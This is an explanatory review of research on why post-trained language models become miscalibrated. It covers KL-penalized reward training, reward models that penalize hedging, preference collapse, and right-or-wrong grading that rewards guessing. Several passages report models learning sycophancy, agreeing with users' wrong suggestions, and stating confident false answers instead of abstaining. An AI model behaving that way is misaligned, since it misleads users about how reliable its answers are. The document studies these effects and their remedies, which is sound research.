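$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,z)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

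The second term, called the KL penalty, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets how much that movement costs. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$. For any two answers, this means that

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where Δ*r* is the difference in their rewards.

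Suppose a calibrated model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers, and the first earns 0.2 more reward. With *β* = 0.1, training raises the odds of the first answer from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*² ≈ 11.1, so the model's confidence in it rises to 92%. If the extra reward is unrelated to whether the answer is true, that answer is still right only 60% of the time. The calibration error has gone from zero to 32 percentage points, although the model's top answer and its accuracy have not changed.

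Cross-entropy training would have prevented this, because raising confidence from 60% to 92% increases the loss from 0.673 to about 1.05. The reward objective doesn't include that loss. Its KL penalty keeps the model close to its old probabilities, whether or not they were accurate, and the developer chooses the penalty's strength, *β*. With *β* = 1, confidence in the example would rise only to 65%, while with *β* = 0.05 it would reach 99%. Two developers could therefore start from equally calibrated base models, use the same reward, and produce assistants with very different calibration.

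The example is idealized, because real training runs often stop before reaching the optimum, and the outcome also depends on which answers the reward favors. The argument also doesn't show that reward-based training must ruin calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that they have no reason to expect calibration from it. SFT differs from reward-based training because it uses the same loss as pretraining. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also groups SFT with pretraining in its theoretical analysis, separately from DPO and reinforcement learning.

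### A test on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and Google's Gemma family (labeled "Gemini" in parts of the paper). For most of them, the study compares a base model with an instruct model, the developer's post-trained version.

The questions came from four sets with free-form answers. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition-level mathematics. The researchers prompted for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They included five solved examples in each prompt and measured answer-frequency confidence from 50 answers to each question.

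| Model | Answer style | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Phrase or sentence | No guarantee | Many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident |
| Instruct | Chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

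Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also very well calibrated. As the theory predicts, calibration was about as good when models answered in full sentences, which allow many wordings of the same answer, as when they answered in single phrases. In one line of Mistral models, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions.

The chain-of-thought result is the most informative because it distinguishes this theory from a simpler one in which only reward-based training harms calibration. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but not when they could reason first. Calibration depends on correcting the estimate a model has of its own answers before it starts writing, and a model can rarely estimate the result of a long calculation in advance.

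Reasoning can make a model underconfident because confidence here is the share of samples that give the most common answer, while accuracy depends only on whether that answer is right. Suppose 70% of the chains of thought for each problem reach the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes. The most common answer is then always right, so the model has 100% accuracy but 70% confidence, which makes it 30 points underconfident. The base models behaved much like this on GSM8K.

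The researchers also tested the condition directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each answer style, they trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) to produce the model's final answer to a GSM8K problem immediately, giving each answer as often as the model itself does. They trained it only on the model's own answers, not on correct ones. The model was well calibrated where the add-on closely matched its distribution of answers, and poorly calibrated where the add-on failed to, which happened mainly with chains of thought. This is modest evidence, because it covers only 15 combinations from one model family and one set of questions, but the theory could easily have failed the test.

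### Results that fit less well

Some comparisons find better calibration in post-trained models than in base models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, at every size and with all three methods of measuring confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. Both results can be right if the measures differ enough. The theory concerns how often a model gives each answer, and a base model with calibrated answers may still be poor at following an instruction to report its confidence.

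*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) is harder to set aside, because it used answer frequency, with ten answers to each TriviaQA question. It compared four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts:

| Reasoning model | Post-training | ECE | Change from counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.156 | +0.042 |
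| Qwen3-14B | SFT only | 0.183 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-14B | SFT only | 0.127 | +0.015 |

Calibration worsened most in one of the two SFT-only models, and the only model whose calibration improved had received reinforcement learning. If a proper loss protected calibration and rewards destroyed it, the two SFT-only models should have stayed best calibrated relative to where they started. Four models with different data can't establish what each method does, but they rule out a simple rule that reinforcement learning harms calibration while SFT preserves it.

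The theory itself suggests two reasons why SFT might fail here. First, these models learned to reason before answering, which can break calibration even in a base model. Second, cross-entropy trains a model to match its training text. Although it is a proper loss, it leads to calibration about the world only when that text reflects how often answers are true. Reasoning models of this kind often learn from answers written by a larger model, and if the larger model is overconfident, the smaller one minimizes its loss by copying that overconfidence.

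Pretraining also leaves models poorly calibrated when they write long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared each base model's average entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is while writing its own text, with its average loss on text written by people. In a calibrated model the two are equal. In Qwen2.5, Llama and Pythia base models, entropy started near the loss but rose as the text grew longer, a form of underconfidence that makes the writing increasingly incoherent.

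This happens because a model learns in pretraining to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues from its own tokens, including its mistakes. One strange word then makes another more likely. Such errors can build up more in a long chain of thought than in a short answer, which may be another reason why the base models in the Apple study gave the same answer too rarely across repeated samples.

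Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, so on this measure post-training counteracted an error from pretraining. It also raised the loss on human text, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle correct its entropy without raising that loss if it could predict how uncertain its future text will be. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a similar condition for short answers, where calibration also depends on how well a model can predict its own output.

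### Scale and the differences between families

If pretraining produces calibration, more pretraining might improve it. There is good evidence of this for multiple-choice questions, where Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for free-form answers. Among base models answering without reasoning, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't disclose how much data and computation went into training.

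Part of the explanation may be that multiple-choice tests also measure whether a model can handle the format. The model has to match each option to its letter and express its uncertainty in a single token, and small models are probably worse at this. The gain Kadavath and colleagues got from adding solved examples to the prompt supports this explanation, because a few examples can teach a model the format but hardly any facts.

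Calibration on long texts improves only slowly as models grow. Cao and colleagues found that the error in entropy scales roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for Wikipedia articles and stories, and −0.3 for code. At those rates, the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, would have about 22% less error on prose and more than three quarters less on code.

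The more important finding for comparing families is that Nakkiran and colleagues saw no significant difference in calibration among the base models they tested, as long as the models answered without reasoning. They contrast this with image classifiers, some of which are well calibrated and others severely overconfident. Their explanation is that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often keep training past that point to improve accuracy. A language model trained too long on repeated data might therefore lose its calibration during pretraining, but none of the tested models seems to have done so.

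If base models from different developers are about equally calibrated, most of the variation between finished models must come from post-training or from how the models are used, such as how long they reason before answering. Pretraining still determines much of what a model knows, which affects its accuracy and discrimination. It may also leave some smaller differences in calibration. In the study by Cao and colleagues, calibration improved faster with size in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than in Llama 2 and Pythia. The researchers suspect that a late stage of pretraining on cleaner, less varied text is responsible, but they couldn't check because only Pythia's training details are public.

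The main weakness of this conclusion is that it rests on open models. Outsiders cannot access the base versions of current Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the largest base model in the Apple study had 72 billion parameters. For leading commercial developers, the evidence comparing models before and after post-training consists mainly of results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2022 and 2023. Ding measured overconfidence in GPT-4.1's repeated answers, which the theory predicts for a post-trained model, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether post-training caused it without access to the base model.

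The theory also covers only one confidence signal, the frequency of answers. The large differences between commercial families are mostly in stated confidence and abstention. A base model's probabilities may contain the information an assistant needs for both, but predicting text doesn't by itself determine what confidence the assistant will state when asked, or how doubtful an answer must be before it declines. Developers largely shape those behaviors in post-training.

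## The view that preference rewards teach models to sound sure

Another explanation is that overconfidence comes from what the reward favors, not from reinforcement learning itself. People who compare answers give lower ratings to those that express doubt, the reward model learns to do the same, and the assistant learns to avoid expressing it. If so, the same training algorithm should produce a less confident assistant when the reward stops penalizing doubt.

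### What people choose when they compare answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four public preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers that expressed certainty.

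Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones (2.95% against 2.72%), although the researchers had expected people to favor them. People seem to penalize doubt rather than reward certainty, but the difference may hardly matter for users. In another experiment by the same team, 25 participants saw a hard question about a capital city and the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was plain, as in "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that only learns to drop its hedges will therefore still sound sure.

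The evidence that annotators dislike hedging is weak, though. The differences are small, and hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude assistants in 2023, the answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones only 32%. Annotators who could spot wrong answers would therefore reject more of the hedged ones, even if they didn't mind the hedging. One of the four collections is also synthetic, judging by its title, so we may learn little from it about human preferences.

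### What reward models learn

Reward models are easier to test, because researchers can keep an answer fixed and change only how sure it sounds. Zhou and colleagues gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions about capital cities, with answers that began in 30 different ways. Answers with plain openings again scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for those that expressed certainty and −1.86 for those that expressed doubt.

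Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a similar test with numerical confidence scores. They used RewardBench, a set of questions that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer, and began each prompt with an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of each answer and attached a random score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. A good reward model should favor high confidence on the chosen answers and low confidence on the rejected ones.

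Every reward model the researchers tested favored high confidence on both chosen and rejected answers, though the strength of the bias varied. When they gave the rejected answer a high confidence score and the chosen answer a low one, the models ranked many more rejected answers first. The bias weakened but persisted when they left out the instruction explaining the scores.

High confidence in a rejected answer isn't always a mistake, which weakens this result a little. One of the rejected answers in the paper, for example, is a reasonable description of how to clean a car. The main comparison also uses only high and low scores, with nothing in between. The result is therefore consistent with a penalty for doubt as well as a preference for certainty, since "Confidence: 2" is itself a kind of hedge.

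Newer reward models still have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four models at or near the top of a current leaderboard, along with the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first column of figures shows how much less often a reward model ranked the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer was hedged. The other two columns show how often a reward model ranked a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer stated plainly. A good reward model would always prefer the hedged version.

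| Reward model | Drop from hedging the right answer | Hedged wrong answer wins, MMLU | Hedged wrong answer wins, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 9.4 points | 37.6% | 31.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 28.3% | 62.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 2.9% | 6.0% |

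All four newer models lost more accuracy than the older one. The older model was close to guessing even without hedges and had less accuracy to lose, so the larger drops don't necessarily mean the bias has grown. But the bias was strong on MMLU, where the Skywork model built on Llama favored the plain version of a wrong answer about 98% of the time.

The newer models' rewards do partly reflect when confidence is appropriate. Fein and colleagues also attached the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" to right answers and recorded which label earned the most reward. In the best model, the most rewarded label correlated at 0.35 with whether the model could pick out the right answer. In the OpenAssistant model, the correlation was about zero.

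The bias is also fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. The drop in accuracy from hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model, and in two of them hedging became a slight advantage. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. Reward models can evidently judge answers well without penalizing hedging. However, Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with any of these rewards, so they couldn't measure how much of the bias an assistant would pick up.

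### What the assistant picks up

The earliest evidence for this view came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Zhou and colleagues compared davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-002, which had gone through SFT, and text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. This fits the view, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the three models.

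Leng and colleagues compared the stated confidence of two open models, Llama 3 8B before and after PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the earlier versions gave ratings across much of the scale from 0 to 10, while the later versions gave mostly ratings near the top. They found the same shift on five other question sets.

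They then ran PPO themselves on an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, with 20,480 prompts. The paper reports that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. When the model answered without reasoning first, ECE fell on four of the six test sets.

Accuracy explains most of this. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, average confidence rose on all six sets, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy rose by more on four of them. The SFT model was already so confident that its confidence could rise only a little.

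Ordinary PPO was also a weak test of the explanation. None of the added instructions asked the model for its confidence, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings could affect the assistant only indirectly. In a second run, the researchers kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Now that its ratings could earn reward, the assistant learned to give nearly the highest one every time. Its average confidence reached about 99% or more on all six sets, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, barely better than chance.

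The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, which the researchers trained with a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty. On TruthfulQA, its average confidence was about 92% with or without the requests for confidence. A biased reward model therefore doesn't produce the same overconfidence in every training run.

### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues designed two repairs, and these double as the best test of whether the content of the reward matters. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers took answers from existing preference data, gave each a high and a low confidence score as before, and continued training the reward model with the loss

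$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here *R* is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, *h* and *l* are high and low confidence, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + $e^{-u}$). The first term pushes the reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers, and the second pushes it to favor low confidence on rejected ones. The researchers kept mostly pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly better, so that the reward model would not learn to favor low confidence on good answers. After this training, the reward model did favor low confidence on rejected answers.

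The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation of the reward. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

The stated confidence *s* now runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers set *w* to 2. Suppose the running average is 1.0. At 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9, while one that scores 0.5 earns only 0.1. At 10% confidence, the weaker answer would earn 0.9.

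The results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA show the effect of each change. Average confidence is again calculated as accuracy plus ECE, so the figure is an upper limit if the model was underconfident on some questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 93% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 94% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 100% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
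| PPO-M | 77.1% | 89% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 82% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

PPO-M used the same starting model, algorithm and prompts as the run that included requests for confidence. Only the reward model differed, and average confidence dropped from nearly 100% to 89%. This is strong evidence, for one model at least, that the reward determines whether reinforcement learning inflates stated confidence. Neither fix did much harm to general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

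The repaired models are less confident, but their confidence isn't much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, neither has a higher AUROC than the SFT model. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C has an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, and an ECE of 0.35.

This may be because PPO-C's adjustment is linear in *s*, so a model gets the most reward by stating 100% if it expects an above-average score and 0% if it expects a below-average one. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it gives a model that is 70% sure no incentive to state 70%. PPO-M likewise trains the reward model only to score high confidence above low confidence, or the reverse. Both methods also rely on the reward model's scores or people's preferences instead of checking whether the answer is right.

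The strength of the adjustment, *w*, also matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 cut PPO-C's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 7.87. Using both repairs together gave an ECE of 0.177, worse than either alone.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to DPO. For a version of Mistral 7B, ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.291 to 0.104. More than a third of that drop came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached 0.212. Discrimination improved slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.62.

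### Preference collapse

Preference training can also make a model overconfident when nobody has any feelings about hedging. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to preference collapse, in which a model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one, collapse means that

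$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>\Pr(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

The left side is how often the model *π* writes the preferred answer when it writes one of the two, and the right side is the share of people who prefer that answer.

A weak KL penalty can produce this gap even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the assistant starts out equally likely to write either. A reward model trained with the standard loss learns a reward difference of ln 1.5, the logarithm of the odds. After training to the optimum, the assistant writes A 60% of the time if the KL penalty's weight *β* is 1, matching people's preferences, but 98% of the time if *β* is 0.1.

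Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The preference-trained open models they studied had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20, measured on the letter probabilities.

Collapse and a bias toward confident wording should affect different confidence signals. Collapse concentrates probability on one answer, so it would appear in token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. A bias in wording would appear in hedges and stated confidence. A model could have only one of these problems, either giving the same answer every time while adding "I'm not sure", or giving varied answers and sounding certain of each.

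The remedies also differ. A reward model that doesn't unfairly penalize hedges would not reduce collapse, while a stronger KL penalty would limit collapse but also slow any other change the reward encourages. Ding found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right, which looks more like collapse than a bias in wording.

It is also unclear how common collapse is. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, describe overconfidence as the main calibration problem in preference-trained models. But they deliberately chose four open models that were already badly calibrated, so their sample can't show how often preference training has this effect.

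### Rewarding agreement with the user

Preference rewards may favor other traits that have little to do with truth, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored agreement with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

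In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (April 2026), Sahoo tested whether such a reward damages calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The prompts contained planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the planted answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for words that expressed certainty. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy with SFT on 3,000 correct answers from TriviaQA and left a third copy unchanged.

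All three copies then answered 1,000 MMLU questions, and Sahoo measured their confidence from the probabilities they gave the four answer letters. Sahoo next applied matrix scaling, which corrects a model's probabilities, fitting the correction on 200 of the questions and applying it to the other 800. The last two columns cover those 800. The "before scaling" figure for the SFT copy is calculated from the paper's statement that scaling cut that copy's ECE by 64%.

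| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE, all questions | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | about 0.10 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.042 |

The sycophantic copy had the highest ECE, but its differences from the unchanged copy (*p* = 0.38) and the SFT copy (*p* = 0.41) were far from statistically significant, so "collapse" is a poor description.

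After scaling, the unchanged copy, which had no training, had an ECE of 0.060, higher than that of the copy trained for sycophancy. This makes it hard to accept Sahoo's interpretation that the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 after scaling is lasting damage from the reward.

This null result is also weak evidence against the wider explanation. The training lasted only 750 steps, and from the start Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answers in two of three sampled prompts. The reward's bonus for words of certainty should change how a model talks about its answers, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of single letters on ordinary exam questions. A test of stated confidence, on questions where the user suggests an answer, would have been more likely to find an effect.

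### How developers could end up with different confidence

If the content of the reward matters, developers who start from similar base models can produce assistants that differ widely in how confident they sound, because the developers hire different annotators, give them different guidelines and train different reward models. A developer can also replace its reward model between two releases without repeating pretraining, which would fit the sharp changes within model families.

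Such differences can be large. Two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied, one from AllenAI and one from Skywork, derive from Llama 3.1 8B. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one 63% of the time, while the Skywork model did so 8% of the time. The gap probably comes from how the two organizations trained their reward models, since the underlying model is nearly the same. Leng and colleagues' comparison of PPO-M with the uncorrected reward model shows that a difference of this kind in the reward model can affect the assistant trained with it.

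Commercial model families already differed in wording by 2023. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT and most Llama 2 assistants expressed certainty more often than doubt, while Claude 2 was more balanced. Size or design also mattered, because the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, expressed doubt more often than certainty. Different preference data could have produced this pattern, but so could many other choices.

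The annotators' role is the least tested part of the explanation. None of these studies gave two groups of annotators different instructions about hedging, trained a reward model on each group's choices and compared the resulting assistants. The experiments that trained assistants used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger reward model may be better at recognizing when doubt is justified, but among the Skywork models built on Qwen, the penalty for hedging fell only from 31 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 23 points at 8 billion.

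Developers now combine preference rewards with written rubrics, automatic graders and checks of whether an answer is right. A rubric that gives credit for justified doubt could cancel the bias, but a language model used as a grader might penalize hedging, as reward models do. The effect depends on the details of each developer's rubrics and graders, which are mostly secret.

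## The view that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess

RLVR avoids the bias against doubt found in reward models because it uses a program to check whether an answer is right, and the result doesn't depend on how confidently the answer is worded. But right-or-wrong grading can still encourage overconfidence. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident false statements survive post-training because developers judge their models mostly by tests that treat abstention as failure, which leads them to produce models that guess.

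### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability *p* of being right. Under the usual grading, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, then answering pays only when

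$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \iff p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold. To set a threshold of *t*, the test needs a penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

A test can have the same effect without negative scores by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, answering is again the better choice only when *p* is above 75%.

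The penalty sets the threshold but doesn't make a model's confidence accurate. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will still answer when the threshold is 75%, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### How common tests treat abstention

Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests that featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how often they reward guessing. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so a bluff might score higher than an honest "I don't know" there too.

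The survey is small, and scoring has changed a little since, as the inclusion of hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking shows.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, shows how much accuracy scores can leave out. The researchers gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a note that only right answers would earn credit.

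| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer, ordinary prompt | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per wrong answer would give GPT-5-mini the higher score.

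GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When prompted to guess, it answered nearly all the questions it had skipped, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. This means only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave under the ordinary prompt. An accuracy score counts these abstentions the same as wrong answers.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose publishing a calibration score beside every accuracy score. Humanity's Last Exam already reports one. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. They would rather change the main score so that abstaining when in doubt no longer lowers a model's rank on the leaderboard.

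### Telling models the stakes

They argue that this change is fair only if the test states the penalty, because otherwise both cautious and bold models have to guess how they will be graded. They call questions that state the penalty "open rubric" and tried them on four commercial models.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. In each table cell, the first number is the average score per question without this method, and the second is the average with it.

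| Model | Ordinary prompt, no penalty | Ordinary prompt, penalty 1 | Told there is no penalty | Told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

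The check lowers every model's score with the ordinary prompt and no penalty, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason not to use it. The check always helps when the prompt states the stakes, partly because the researchers replaced it in the no-penalty case with a different step, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

The scores without the check are better evidence about guessing. Telling Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok that errors would not be penalized raised their accuracy by at most one point, so they must already have been answering almost every question they could get right. This fits the paper's claim that models are always in exam mode. Claude fits that claim less well, since its accuracy rose by nine points.

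All four models scored higher under the penalty of 1 when the prompt announced it, which shows that they can adjust to the stakes. But they didn't adjust enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where every model scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining from every question. A calibrated model that followed the threshold rule would have an expected score of at least zero.

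These results can't show that leaderboards caused the models' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They can only do so indirectly, through developers, who choose the data, methods and model versions that raise scores. Developers can resist the pressure to score well, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini, which was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

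The argument also does not by itself explain differences between families. All developers face the same leaderboards, which should push all of them toward guessing, so leaderboards can explain why one family guesses more than another only if developers respond to them differently.

### The same scoring inside training

RLVR can teach guessing more directly, because it uses right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward. In GRPO, an answer becomes more likely if it earns more than the average for its group of samples and less likely if it earns less. An abstention earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so the reward can make abstaining less likely but never more likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right and the other seven are abstentions, training makes abstaining less likely. If all eight are wrong or abstentions, they all earn 0 and the reward changes nothing.

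The incentive to guess should make models abstain less often, but it doesn't predict that they will state high confidence. Plain RLVR gives a right answer 1 point whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence, so a model could guess every time and still state its confidence accurately.

Stated confidence is very high after RLVR. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They asked for its confidence only after training. The ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's ECE and Brier score both equaled its error rate, 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures.

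On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, so the effect on confidence is easier to see. ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. The base model's stated confidence was thus already far too high, and RLVR removed the little variation that was left.

### Why RLVR doesn't correct overconfidence

A possible reason is that RLVR has no better behavior to reinforce. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. The models reasoned in writing and then chose an option, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the token naming that option.

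Before any further training, the models gave 64 responses to each question from CommonsenseQA and from a content-moderation test in which they label a prompt safe or unsafe. The chosen option had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and test. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's own responses more likely than others, and hardly any of these responses expressed moderate confidence.

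The paper calls these starting points base models, but their names match Qwen's post-trained releases. The models' overconfidence may therefore come from earlier post-training rather than pretraining.

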